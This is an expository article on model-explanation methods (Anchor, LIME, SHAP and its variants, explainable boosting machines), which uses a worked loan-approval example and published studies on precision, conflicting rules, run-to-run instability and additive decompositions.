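B's anchor, "if income is low, reject", covers only applicants with a low income. It does not imply that applicants with a high income will get the loan, and the model in fact rejects two of the four combinations with a high income and approves the other two. The anchor is also valid for an applicant C, who has a low income and high debt. If both applicants raise their income to high, the model approves B but still rejects C, and this difference cannot be predicted from the anchor they share.

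In a counterfactual simulation test, an anchor predicts the model's output only for edits that keep its conditions true. If an edit breaks a condition, the sensible answer for someone who has only the anchor is "I don't know". B's anchor correctly predicts another rejection if B's debt rises or B's credit history turns bad, but it doesn't cover the one change that would get B the loan. LIME does better on that change. With a narrow kernel, it gave income a weight of 0.45 near B, close to the true effect of 0.5.

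A feature outside the rule can still influence the prediction. For applicant C, "debt is high" is also an anchor, with the same precision and coverage as "income is low". Anchor will return only one of the two, though either would be enough by itself.

### Precision depends on the copies

The 95% in an anchor's guarantee is a share of the altered copies, so it depends on how Anchor makes them. For tabular data, Anchor fixes the features named in the rule and draws the values of the others together from a validation data set. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) treats precision as a case of "local sufficiency", the probability that another input covered by the explanation gets the same output. This probability is undefined until someone chooses a distribution of inputs.

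Suppose that 96% of the people in the validation data have low debt, whatever their income. The rule "income is high" then has a precision of 0.96 for applicant A. It passes the test and covers twice as many combinations of features as the correct two-condition rule, so Anchor selects it. The rule is wrong for every high-income applicant with high debt, and only for them. If a bank later used the model on a population in which half the applicants had high debt, the rule's precision would drop to 0.5.

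In some domains the copies are not realistic at all. For images, Ribeiro and colleagues kept the patches named in the rule and laid another picture over the rest. Their anchor for a photograph of a beagle held for copies in which the dog had a human body or was under water. They found this informative because it showed how little of the photograph the network needed to classify it as a beagle, but they acknowledged that finding good distributions for generating copies remains a challenge.

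Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, measured how often anchors fail outside the copies. They translated boosted-tree models into logical formulas so that a solver could search all possible inputs for one that met an anchor's conditions but got a different prediction. On two of their five data sets, the solver found such an input for more than 99% of the cases they explained, and on two others for more than 80%. In one example, a model classified a pit viper as a reptile, and the anchor was "no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins". A toad in the same data set also met all four conditions, but the model classified it as an amphibian. A rule without exceptions needed six conditions.

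These percentages look worse than they are, because a single exception among all possible inputs counts as a failure in this test, while an anchor allows exceptions in up to 5% of the copies. Many of the possible inputs may also be combinations that never occur. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) defends the test as fair because the Anchor paper describes an anchor as a rule under which changes to the other features "do not matter". That description is informal, however, and the paper's formal definition says "with high probability". On real test data, Ribeiro and colleagues measured average precisions between 93.4% and 99.7% for three models on each of three data sets, close to or above the target in every case. An anchor therefore seems to be a good guide to inputs that resemble the validation data, but it doesn't guarantee the model's prediction for any particular one.

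An anchor can include a feature that the model did not rely on. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) ran Anchor on decision trees, where it is possible to see which features the tree checked to make a prediction. The anchors often included features the tree had not checked.

### Which words enter an anchor

Text classifiers allow a more exact analysis. Lopardo and colleagues studied a version of Anchor that tries every possible rule, applied to classifiers that count words and give rare words more weight. The Anchor paper describes replacing words with similar ones, but the default code replaces them with a meaningless placeholder. In each copy of the text, every word outside the rule independently has a 1/2 chance of being replaced.

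They proved that this version never includes a word that the classifier ignores. But it can leave out a word that the classifier needs if the word occurs often enough in the text. For example, suppose a classifier labels a review as positive only if it contains both "great" and "food", and a review contains "great" five times and "food" once. Anchor removes each occurrence separately, so at least one "great" remains in 1 − (1/2)^5, or about 97%, of the copies. The rule "food" alone therefore passes the 95% threshold and becomes the anchor. A reader would wrongly expect a positive label for any review that mentions food. LIME avoids this error because it removes all occurrences of a word together.

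Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers*, found that for linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each word, Anchor ranks the words by their weight multiplied by their rarity and adds them from the top until the rule is precise enough. The rule therefore contains the words that pushed hardest towards the prediction, and never those that pushed against it. If a review is classified as positive despite the word "slow", LIME can show that "slow" counted against the prediction, but an anchor cannot. The result relies on an approximation of the precision, though experiments on three sets of reviews supported it. The match was weaker for reviews that were easy to classify, because several rules can be precise enough and the code picks one of them at random.

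### Long rules and unstable rules

When an input lies close to the model's decision boundary, almost any change flips the prediction, so the anchor has to fix nearly every feature. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a man to whom a model gave a 57% probability of earning more than $50,000. His anchor has nine of the twelve possible conditions, including his country, race, age range and occupation. A reader can learn little from it except that the case is close, and it applies to hardly anyone else. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that a LIME explanation may be more useful here, although people may still apply it too widely.

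Long anchors are uncommon but not negligible. Amoukou and Brunel (2021), in *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules*, report the lengths of 991 anchors for a random forest trained on American health survey data with 17 features. About 71% had a single condition, but 35 anchors had eight or more, and the longest had 16. The longest rule from their own method, Sufficient Rules, had seven conditions on the same data.

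They also tested whether similar inputs get similar rules. For each of 100 inputs per data set, they made 50 copies with random noise too small to change the prediction, and counted how many different rules each method returned.

| Data set | Anchor | Sufficient Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Compas (reoffending) | 10 | 1.5 |
| Nhanesi (health survey) | 6.83 | 1.1 |
| Attrition (employees leaving) | 14 | 1.13 |

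Noise in the inputs is only part of the reason. On Compas, Anchor returned an average of seven different rules even when Amoukou and Brunel added no noise. Random sampling must account for those seven, because it affects both the precision estimates and the choice between equally good rules. Applicant C has two perfect anchors, so two runs could easily return different rules for C without either being wrong. The count also includes rules that differ only by an extra condition, so it doesn't measure how much the explanations differ in substance. Still, someone who receives one anchor can't know that another run might have produced a different one.

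### Anchors that contradict each other

Two anchors may apply to the same new input and give opposite predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues recognised this possibility in 2018 but thought it unlikely, partly because each rule is so precise. They also recommended showing people a selection of anchors with little overlap.

Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, repeated the original experiments on income, reoffending and loan data with four types of model. They generated an anchor for every input in the validation data, then used a logic solver to check each pair of rules with different predictions. A pair conflicts if some possible input satisfies both rules. They found conflicts in all twelve combinations of dataset and model. The table gives the percentage of pairs that conflicted.

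| Model | Reoffending | Loans | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.31 | 2.47 | 4.03 |
| Random forest | 0.25 | 1.18 | 3.27 |
| Logistic regression | 7.81 | 9.38 | 7.86 |
| Neural network | 0.52 | 1.07 | 3.61 |

Small percentages can still mean many conflicts. For the boosted trees on the income data, 4.03% amounts to 3,195 pairs. Siala and colleagues suggest that more accurate models tend to have a lower percentage of conflicts, but on the loan data, logistic regression had the highest percentage despite having almost the highest test accuracy of the four models.

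The solver excluded impossible values of a single feature, such as an age both under 30 and over 40, but not unlikely combinations of different features. Some of the conflicts may therefore involve combinations that no real person has, and the percentages do not measure how often a real applicant would meet the conditions of two contradictory rules.

In the loan model, two anchors can conflict even though both meet the guarantee. When all eight combinations are equally likely, every anchor has a precision of 1 and no two can contradict each other. In the validation data with 96% low debt, A's anchor is "if income is high, approve". An applicant with a high income and high debt gets the anchor "if debt is high, reject", which has a precision of 1. Both rules apply to this applicant, and the first is wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues propose warning the user about such conflicts and perhaps raising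 the precision threshold. Here a threshold of 0.97 would be enough, because "income is high" would no longer pass and the search would add low debt to the rule.

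## How SHAP divides one prediction among the features

SHAP gives every feature a number for its contribution to the prediction, whereas an anchor does not show how much each of its conditions contributed. SHAP uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its players. The players join the group one at a time in random order, and each receives the amount that joining adds to the winnings. A player's Shapley value is the average of this amount over all possible orders.

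In SHAP the features are the players, and the model's expected output takes the place of the winnings. Let S be a set of features whose values are known. Then v(S) is the expected output when the features in S keep the values they have in the input x and the others come from a reference distribution:

v(S) = average of f(x_S, z_rest), with z drawn from the reference distribution

With no features known, v is the average prediction, and with all of them known it is f(x). For a model with M features, the SHAP score of feature i is

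φ_i = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] · (v(S and i) − v(S))

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. In any order, the steps lead from the average prediction to f(x), so the scores must add up to the gap between the two:

Σ φ_i = f(x) − average prediction

Lundberg and Lee call this requirement local accuracy. They also require that a feature absent from the input score zero, and that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every situation. They proved that, for a given v, only Shapley's formula meets all three requirements. The proof does not settle how to choose v, or whether averaging over every set of features is a good idea. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) object that some of these sets predict the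 output poorly and add noise. They also point out that positive and negative steps can cancel, leaving a feature that influences the prediction with a score near zero.

### SHAP on the loan model

The natural reference distribution for the loan model is all eight applicants, whose average score is 0.375. The table gives v(S) for applicants A and B.

| Known features | Expected score for A | Expected score for B |
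|---|---|---|
| none | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| income | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| debt | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| history | 0.525 | 0.525 |
| income and debt | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| income and history | 0.65 | 0.4 |
| debt and history | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| all three | 0.9 | 0.4 |

If A's high income comes before debt in the order, it raises the expected score by 0.125, for example from 0.375 to 0.5. If it comes after debt, it raises the score by 0.25, for example from 0.5 to 0.75. Each case occurs in three of the six orders, so the SHAP value of A's income is the average, 0.1875. Debt gets the same value by the same reasoning, and a good history adds 0.15 in every order.

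| Applicant | Income | Debt | History | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.1875 | +0.1875 | +0.15 | 0.9 − 0.375 = 0.525 |
| B | −0.1875 | +0.0625 | +0.15 | 0.4 − 0.375 = 0.025 |

A and B both have low debt, but the SHAP value of low debt is three times as large for A as for B. For B, low debt raises the expected score by 0.125 if income is still unknown, and by nothing if income is already known to be low. The SHAP value is the average of these two effects, 0.0625.

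SHAP can also explain the decision, coded as 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. The average decision is 0.25, and A's scores are 0.375 for income, 0.375 for debt and 0 for credit history.

### A share of a difference, not a slope

None of these SHAP scores gives the effect of changing a feature. If A's income fell, the model's score for A would drop by 0.5, although the SHAP score for A's income is 0.1875. If B's debt rose, the model's score for B would stay at 0.4, although low debt has a positive SHAP score. Subtracting the SHAP score for A's income from A's 0.9 gives 0.7125, which is not the model's score for any applicant.

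Lundberg and Lee show that in a linear model with independent features, SHAP gives a feature with weight w and value x a score of w(x − average x). The score therefore depends on how far the feature is from its average, as well as on its weight. An applicant with average income gets an income score of zero, however steeply the output rises with income. The same formula applies to credit history in the loan model. Its weight is 0.3 and half of all applicants have a good history, so a good history scores 0.3 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.15 and a bad one scores −0.15.

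The sign of a SHAP score doesn't show which way to move the feature. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (Albini, Long and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of two rejected applicants with similar SHAP scores. To be accepted, one has to lower the most important feature and the other has to raise it. The paper adds an arrow to each score to show whether the feature is above or below its average in the comparison group.

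### Filling in the absent features

Interventional SHAP draws values for the unknown features from the whole population, while conditional SHAP draws them only from people who share the known values. The two methods give the same result in the loan model because its features are independent.

Now suppose the bank also records home ownership, which the model ignores, and that in the data all homeowners and nobody else have a good credit history. Interventional SHAP gives home ownership a score of zero. In conditional SHAP, knowing that A owns a home reveals A's credit history, so whichever of the two features comes first in the order gets the full 0.15. Averaged over the orders, each scores 0.075. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) reports the same effect in a model that predicts five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference.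 Body mass index was not an input, but conditional SHAP still gave it a nonzero score.

Chen and colleagues argue that neither approach is wrong, and that the choice depends on whether the user wants to understand the model or the world. In a loan experiment, they ranked each applicant's features by SHAP score and set the top ones to their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they used the interventional ranking than when they used the conditional one. The test favours interventional SHAP by design, because in a linear model like theirs, a feature's interventional score is exactly how much the prediction changes when that feature is set to its average. In a second experiment, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 out of 1,000 genes, and conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40. The interventional version is better for a rejected applicant who wants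 to know how the bank's model works. Its weakness is that it runs the model on combinations of values that may never occur.

### How the scores are computed

An exact calculation needs v(S) for every set of features. That is 1,024 sets for 10 features and more than a billion for 30. Kernel SHAP reduces the work by fitting a weighted sum, much as LIME does. It takes a sample of the sets, estimates v(S) for each from the background data, and fits one coefficient per feature. Lundberg and Lee proved that the coefficients equal the SHAP scores if each set has the weight

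(M − 1) / [C(M, |S|) · |S| · (M − |S|)]

where C(M, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty set and the full set, which forces the scores to add up correctly. With ten features, a set that keeps nine of x's values has a weight of 0.1, and so does a set that keeps only one. A set that keeps five has a weight of 0.0014. LIME's kernel would favour the copy with nine unchanged features because it is closer to x, but Kernel SHAP treats the nearly unchanged copy and the nearly replaced one alike.

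Tree SHAP works only on models built from decision trees and uses their structure to compute exact scores without going through every set of features. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* notes that both algorithms typically compute interventional scores. It proves that computing these scores exactly is feasible for tree ensembles that output a number, but intractable for neural networks and for tree ensembles that output a class. A bank with a boosted-tree model can therefore get an exact explanation more easily for the model's credit score than for its decision.

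### In what sense SHAP is local

SHAP is a local method, but its reference distribution is normally the whole population, so it explains why this applicant's score differs from the average. Albini and colleagues describe this as a contrastive question, and the question changes with the reference distribution. Suppose a bank compares B only with approved applicants, whose average score is 0.75. B's income then gets a SHAP value of −0.5, debt 0 and history +0.15. These values fit B's situation much better than the earlier ones, because a higher income is the only single change that would get B the loan.

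In real data, the approved applicants may have little in common with the person who was rejected. Albini and colleagues therefore use the 100 nearest inputs that got the other decision as the background. They tested this method on two credit data sets and one of wine ratings by simulating people who change their top-ranked features until the decision flips. Their method usually required smaller changes than three standard backgrounds did. The simulation depends on assumptions about how people respond to an explanation, so it doesn't show that real applicants would benefit. Their method also used the arrows described above, computed for each person, while the standard methods used one fixed direction per feature.

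Neighbourhood SHAP, by Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, keeps the Shapley formula but gives reference points less weight the farther they are from x. The user sets a width that controls how quickly the weight falls. With a very large width, the method becomes ordinary Kernel SHAP. As the width shrinks, every score goes to zero, because the scores add up to the difference between f(x) and the average prediction in the neighbourhood of x.

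The loan model shows what happens in between. Let each feature of a reference applicant match the explained applicant's with probability p, independently of the others. When A's income comes before debt, it adds 0.5p − 0.5p² to the expected score, and when it comes after debt it adds 0.5 − 0.5p. The average is

A's income score = 0.25(1 − p²)

| Applicant and background | Income | Debt | History | Average score of background |
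|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, p = 0.5 (everyone) | +0.1875 | +0.1875 | +0.15 | 0.375 |
| A, p = 0.9 | +0.0475 | +0.0475 | +0.03 | 0.775 |
| B, p = 0.5 (everyone) | −0.1875 | +0.0625 | +0.15 | 0.375 |
| B, p = 0.9 | −0.0475 | +0.0025 | +0.03 | 0.415 |

As LIME's samples get closer to A, its weight for income, 0.5p, rises to 0.45 at p = 0.9 and approaches the true local effect of 0.5. SHAP's score shrinks instead, because hardly any difference is left to divide among the features.

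The small scores still contain local information. To recover it, we can divide them by 1 − p, the chance that a reference applicant differs on a given feature. At p = 0.9, this gives 0.475 for A's income and 0.3 for A's history, whose true effects are 0.5 and 0.3. It gives 0.025 for B's low debt, close to the true effect of zero. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues similarly recommend rescaling the scores, for example by the sum of their absolute values, before comparing different widths.

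In experiments with Neighbourhood SHAP, narrowing the neighbourhood could reverse the sign of a feature's score. One model predicted daily bicycle rentals. For a hot day, with a temperature of 0.82 on a scale where the median was 0.50, ordinary SHAP gave temperature a positive score and Neighbourhood SHAP gave it a negative one. The correlation between temperature and rentals was +0.47 across all days but −0.08 among days about as hot as this one. The second correlation is very weak, and it describes the data rather than the model. The reversal was clearer in a house-price example, where the correlation between price and the share of lower-status residents in the area was −0.76 overall and +0.15 among similar homes.

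They also used the scores to predict the model's output on altered inputs close to x. On four data sets, scores from a narrow neighbourhood predicted this output significantly better than scores from a wide one. The advantage was smaller with more features, where distances are less informative.

A final experiment used a model built to deceive, which predicted reoffending from race alone on realistic inputs but switched to an unrelated column when the input looked artificial. Ordinary SHAP gave that column part of the credit because it fills in absent features with values from unrelated people, which can create unrealistic inputs. Neighbourhood SHAP creates fewer of these inputs, and the column had no effect on its scores for the ten people tested.

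The user still has to choose a width, and narrow widths give noisy scores where data are sparse. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues suggest plotting the scores over a range of widths, which doesn't require running the model again because only the weights change.

### Explaining regions instead of points

Amoukou and Brunel show how the population affects a SHAP score with a function of six features, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. The output is x₁ + x₂ when x₆ is zero or less, and x₃ + x₄ otherwise. For an input where x₆ is negative, changing x₃ does not affect the output. But in half of all orders, x₃ is added while x₆ is still unknown, and the output then depends on x₃ for half of the background. The formula therefore gives x₃ a score of 0.25x₃ and the active feature x₁ a score of 0.75x₁. B's low debt gets its score of 0.0625 in the same way. The scores are correct as comparisons with the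 population, but they would mislead a reader who wants to know which features the model used for this input.

Their alternative, R-LOCO, first measures how much the error on each data point grows when a feature is left out. It then groups points with similar patterns of growth and gives each point its group's average pattern. On the six-feature function, excluding x₆, 97% of the features that R-LOCO ranked highest were truly active at the input, compared with 53% for LIME and 41% for SHAP. On a more complicated function with interactions, the share was 67% for R-LOCO and 44% for both LIME and SHAP.

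The 41% is surprisingly low. By the formula above, an inactive feature outranks an active one only if its value is more than three times as large, so about 80% of the top two places should go to active features. It isn't clear what in the experiment explains the gap. The underlying objection still holds, because about 20% of those places would go to inactive features even with exact scores.

One drawback of R-LOCO is that everyone in a region gets the same explanation. Its scores also have no sign, because they measure a loss of accuracy. It can also miss a boundary between regions. If the output is x₂ on one side and −x₂ on the other, leaving out a feature raises the squared error equally on both sides, so Amoukou and Brunel had to add signed errors to tell the two sides apart. An advantage is that the regions can be described. A small decision tree trained to predict the regions split first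 on the sign of x₆, which is where the function changes.

### Running SHAP twice

SHAP rarely uses the whole population as its background. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used 100 rows, as the SHAP library's tutorials commonly do. They ran the explanation five times without changing the model or the input. For a neural network trained on 36,000 borrowers from the Give Me Some Credit data set, the most important feature differed in 42.9% of the pairs of runs. The set of top three features differed in 49% of pairs with 100 background rows and in 19% with 1,600.

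Results were more stable on other data sets. The leading feature differed in only 4.4% of pairs on the German credit data and 5.9% on the diabetes data. But for one German applicant, to whom the model gave a 94% probability of being a bad risk, each feature ranked in the top three in no more than three of the five runs. Two of this applicant's runs had no top-three feature in common.

The scores themselves usually moved very little. Small movements are enough to change a ranking when features have similar scores, as income and debt do for applicant A. With a sampled background, A's two scores differ by

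income score − debt score = 0.5 × (share with low debt − share with high income)

If a sample of 100 happens to contain 52 people with high incomes and 47 with low debt, debt ranks above income by 0.025. Income may rank first in the next sample. Both runs are accurate to within a few hundredths, but someone shown only the top reason would then see a different one in each run.

Hwang and colleagues don't attribute all the variation to the background rows, because some may come from Kernel SHAP sampling the sets of features. The Give Me Some Credit data has ten features, and the sampling budget covered all 1,024 sets, so the background rows are the likely cause. On the German data, which has 16 features, it is unclear how much each source contributed.

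*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* also tested a shortcut that replaces the background with 100 cluster centres. The explanations then hardly varied between runs, but they could still differ from those computed with the full training data. For a decision tree on the Give Me Some Credit data, the top three features differed in 89% of cases, compared with 6% when the background was made of randomly chosen rows. Agreement between runs therefore doesn't show that an explanation matches the one from the full data. *RelShap* (2026) argues that the choice of reference data has a negligible effect as long as its distribution matches the training data, and that the danger comes from manipulated or heavily skewed backgrounds. That is reasonable for large backgrounds, but a random sample of 100 can match the population on average and still reorder the top features.

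### From single predictions to a global ranking

To rank features for a whole model, users often average the absolute values of each feature's SHAP scores over many inputs. They use absolute values because positive and negative scores would otherwise cancel out. In the loan model, where the features are independent and the background is the population, the average of each feature's signed scores is exactly zero.

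Income's SHAP value is ±0.1875 for applicants with low debt and ±0.0625 for those with high debt, so its average size is 0.125. Debt has the same average. Credit history's value is ±0.15 for everyone, so it ranks first globally, although it ranks last in A's explanation and never changes a decision. If we use SHAP to explain the decisions instead, credit history's average drops to zero, and income and debt average 0.25 each.

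The average shows how much a feature typically influences the output, in the output's own units, but not the direction of the effect or which people it applies to. The figure of 0.125 also hides the interaction, in which income matters three times as much for people with low debt. A plot of the individual scores against income would show this, because applicants with the same high income would appear at two heights, 0.1875 and 0.0625. In a purely additive model, each value of a feature would have only one height, and the plot would trace the feature's shape function, shifted so that its average is zero.

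Shapley effects, another global measure described by Amoukou and Brunel, can rank the features differently. They apply the same formula to the share of the output's variance that each set of features explains. In the loan model, income and debt each account for about 34% of the variance and credit history for 32%, so history comes last. The ranking differs because variance squares differences, which gives extra weight to the large ones that income and debt make for some applicants.

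## Explainable boosting machines and other models that can be read directly

In a purely additive model, a plot of SHAP scores traces curves that the model already contains, so a reader can look at the curves themselves. Statisticians call this kind of model a generalised additive model. It has one function per feature and adds up their values:

g(expected output) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_M(x_M)

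β₀ is a constant. The other terms are what Lou, Caruana and Gehrke (2012), in *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression*, call shape functions. A shape function can rise, level off and fall again, which a single weight cannot express. The link function g sets the scale on which the contributions add up. For a numerical output such as the loan model's score, g can leave the output unchanged. For a yes/no outcome, the sum is usually the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a yes. A contribution of +1 then raises a probability of 10% to 23%, and one of 50% to 73%.

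A sum of single-feature functions cannot express an interaction between features. *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (Lou, Caruana and colleagues, 2013) therefore added functions of two features, f_ij(x_i, x_j), for selected pairs. A heat map can show each of these functions in full, so the model stays readable. The explainable boosting machine is a fast implementation of this design.

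### How the functions are fitted

The original training procedure builds the functions from many small corrections:

1. Start by predicting the average for everyone, and compute the errors.
2. Fit a small decision tree to the errors using only the first feature, and add a small fraction of its correction to f₁.
3. Recompute the errors and do the same for the next feature, until every feature has had a turn.
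4. Repeat the cycle many times. Nori and colleagues recommended 5,000 rounds for the best results.
5. Keep the single-feature functions fixed, and fit functions for selected pairs to the errors that remain.

Each tree in the first stage uses a single feature, so the trees that use income add up to one function of income. The finished model stores this function as a lookup table.

The small steps matter when features are correlated. Suppose, as in the earlier SHAP example, that all homeowners have a good credit history and nobody else does. If each turn made the full correction, whichever feature came first would get the whole contribution of ±0.15 and the other would get nothing. With steps of 1%, the first gets 0.0754 and the second gets 0.0746, so the order hardly matters. The resulting model uses home ownership, although the loan model ignores it.

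InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, a page in the Python library's documentation, notes that the default training changed in February 2024. Training no longer takes the features strictly in turn, and it now smooths the functions. These changes can improve accuracy. They may also cause two versions of the library to produce different curves from the same data, although each set of curves describes its own model exactly.

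Choosing the pairs is harder than fitting them, because 46 features form 1,035 pairs. Lou and colleagues rank the pairs with a shortcut called FAST. For each pair, FAST cuts each feature's range once, which divides the data into four groups, and predicts the average remaining error in each group. It ranks the pairs by how much their best cuts reduce the squared error. On an artificial function with 11 interacting pairs, FAST ranked ten of them first but put the last one below a pair that does not interact. The run took about ten seconds, while one of the more accurate alternatives took almost a week. FAST does less well with many features, and with 100 it needed at least a million data points to rank the pairs reasonably accurately.

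### The loan model as a sum

Suppose we fit an additive model to the loan model's scores, first without a pair term. The average score is 0.375. Applicants with a high income average 0.5 and those with a low income average 0.25, so the income function is +0.125 for high income and −0.125 for low income. The debt function is +0.125 for low debt and −0.125 for high debt, and the credit history function is ±0.15.

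| Income | Debt | History | Additive score | Additive decision | Pair term needed | Loan model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | low | good (A) | 0.775 | approve | +0.125 | 0.9 |
| high | low | bad | 0.475 | reject (wrong) | +0.125 | 0.6 |
| high | high | good | 0.525 | approve (wrong) | −0.125 | 0.4 |
| high | high | bad | 0.225 | reject | −0.125 | 0.1 |
| low | low | good (B) | 0.525 | approve (wrong) | −0.125 | 0.4 |
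| low | low | bad | 0.225 | reject | −0.125 | 0.1 |
| low | high | good | 0.275 | reject | +0.125 | 0.4 |
| low | high | bad | −0.025 | reject | +0.125 | 0.1 |

The additive decision is wrong for three of the eight applicants: the one with a high income, high debt and a good history; the one with a high income, low debt and a bad history; and B. The decision uses the same weighted sum that LIME gives for every applicant when its kernel has no locality.

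These errors count against the explanation only if the additive model is a surrogate, meaning a stand-in used to explain another model. If the bank decides with the loan model and fits the additive one only to explain it, the terms 0.375 − 0.125 + 0.125 + 0.15 = 0.525 wrongly predict that B gets the loan. If the bank decides with the additive model itself, B does get the loan, and the same terms show exactly why, as an additive model's terms do for every input.

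Adding the pair term makes the surrogate exact too. After the first stage, the remaining errors are +0.125 when income and debt are both favourable or both unfavourable, and −0.125 otherwise. FAST would find this pair immediately because the four combinations of income and debt account for all the remaining error, while the other two pairs account for none.

Even an exact model can have more than one reading. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) point out in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* that a model with interactions can be split into terms in many ways. The loan model's original formula adds 0.5 only when income is high and debt is low, so it has no separate income term. The version in the table has one, which adds 0.125 when income is high, but both versions give the same scores. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, shift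 every term so that its average over the training data is zero. This still allows more than one split, since the original pair term minus 0.125 also averages zero. Fitting single features before pairs narrows the choice further, because it credits single features with as much as they can explain before crediting any pair.

### Reading the model and a single prediction

To explain a single prediction, we look up the applicant's value in each function:

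- A: 0.375 + 0.125 (income) + 0.125 (debt) + 0.15 (history) + 0.125 (pair) = 0.9
- B: 0.375 − 0.125 (income) + 0.125 (debt) + 0.15 (history) − 0.125 (pair) = 0.4

Low debt contributes 0.125 to both scores, whereas its SHAP value is 0.1875 for A and 0.0625 for B. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023) use this difference to define global and local explanations in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*. In a global explanation, a term depends only on its own features, so two people with the same values for those features get the same contribution. In a local explanation, a term may also depend on all the person's other features.

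The terms also give the exact effect of changing an input. If B's income rises, the income term and the pair term each go from −0.125 to +0.125, so the score rises by 0.5. A reader who looked only at the income function would expect a rise of 0.25.

To summarize the whole model, InterpretML's *Group Importances* describes averaging the absolute value of each term's contributions over the training data. In the loan model, this gives 0.15 for history and 0.125 each for income, debt and the income-debt pair. Lou and colleagues used the standard deviation of each term, which gives the same numbers here because each term takes only two values, equal in size and opposite in sign.

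### The link with SHAP

SHAP divides each pair term equally between its two features. A's income score is therefore the income term plus half the pair term:

0.125 + ½ × 0.125 = 0.1875

A feature's SHAP score is its own term, plus half of every pair term it belongs to, a third of every three-feature term it belongs to, and so on. For B's low debt, this gives 0.125 − ½ × 0.125 = 0.0625. Hiabu and colleagues proved this rule for interventional SHAP on any model, provided that the terms follow a particular convention, as the terms above do.

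A feature can affect a model's output and still have a SHAP score of zero, because its own term and its share of an interaction term can cancel. Hiabu and colleagues give the example x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, where both features have a mean of zero, a variance of one and a correlation of 0.3. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −0.7, the term for x₁ is 0.4 and its half of the interaction term is −0.4, so its SHAP score is zero. But raising x₁ by 1 from that point would lower the output by 0.4.

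Cancellation can also affect a global ranking. In the loan model, the usual average of absolute SHAP scores puts credit history first. Hiabu and colleagues suggest taking absolute values before adding the parts together. Income and debt then each get 0.125 + 0.0625 = 0.1875 and rank above credit history, at 0.15.

Bordt and von Luxburg derived the same rule in a different way and extended it to explanations that contain interactions. Their n-Shapley values give scores to groups of up to n features. With n = 2, A's explanation consists of the four terms above. They also proved that interventional SHAP recovers the shape functions of any model without interactions, even if its features are correlated. Conditional SHAP is guaranteed to do so only if the features are independent. To test this recovery in practice, they trained an additive model with the InterpretML library and explained it with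 Kernel SHAP. The scores they plotted for one feature lay almost exactly on its shape function.

An individual's SHAP scores cannot show whether the model contains interactions. A purely additive model could give A the same scores of 0.1875, 0.1875 and 0.15 as the loan model. The two models' predictions would then differ if A's income fell, because only the loan model has a pair term that also changes with income.

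The link does not make every black box readable. A full decomposition has a term for every set of features, and Bordt and von Luxburg found that a random forest predicting income relied on very high-order interactions. These interactions are also hard to estimate. When Bordt and von Luxburg tested a function built from a single seven-feature interaction, they could detect the interaction reliably but could not measure it precisely with a reasonable number of samples.

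### A model of pneumonia risk

Caruana and colleagues describe a project from the mid-1990s to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A rule-based model learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death. This was true in the data because they usually went straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked. But a hospital that used the rule to send them home would have put them in danger.

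Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project and had presumably learned the same pattern. The researchers knew how to correct it, but they could not tell what other dangerous patterns a network might contain. So they chose logistic regression, a simpler model with one weight per feature.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with pair terms on 9,847 patients from the project and tested it on another 4,352. The model had 46 single-feature terms and 10 pair terms. The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. So did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two effects that researchers on the original project had not noticed. An expert can set such a term to zero or redraw its graph. Because each term averages zero, deleting one doesn't change the average risk score.

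Deleting a feature's terms from a fitted model can give different predictions from retraining without the feature. Hiabu and colleagues simulated salaries for men who worked 40 hours a week on average and women who worked 30. Everyone earned one unit per hour, and men received 20 units extra. A model trained without sex as a feature predicted a gap of 29.79 units between men and women, because hours acted as a proxy for sex. When they trained a model with sex included and then dropped every term involving it, the gap was 10.57, close to the 10 units that the difference in hours explains.

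An exact reading of the model can still mislead someone who takes it as medical knowledge. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients have a recorded heart rate of zero, which means the staff did not measure it or assumed it was normal. No patient has a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The graph of the heart-rate function correctly shows the contribution the model assigns to a rate of 80, but no data support that value.

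### Short trees and decision sets

Other readable models consist of rules. A decision tree asks a sequence of questions, and a decision set is a collection of separate if-then rules. Either can express the loan model's decisions in full:

- If income is high and debt is low, approve.
- Otherwise, reject.

The first line is the anchor for applicant A, and the second covers everyone who fails its conditions. Together they show that a higher income would get B the loan but would not be enough for an applicant who also has high debt. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, observe that a decision set contains all the information needed to answer questions about it perfectly. Any mistakes must therefore come from how people read the rules.

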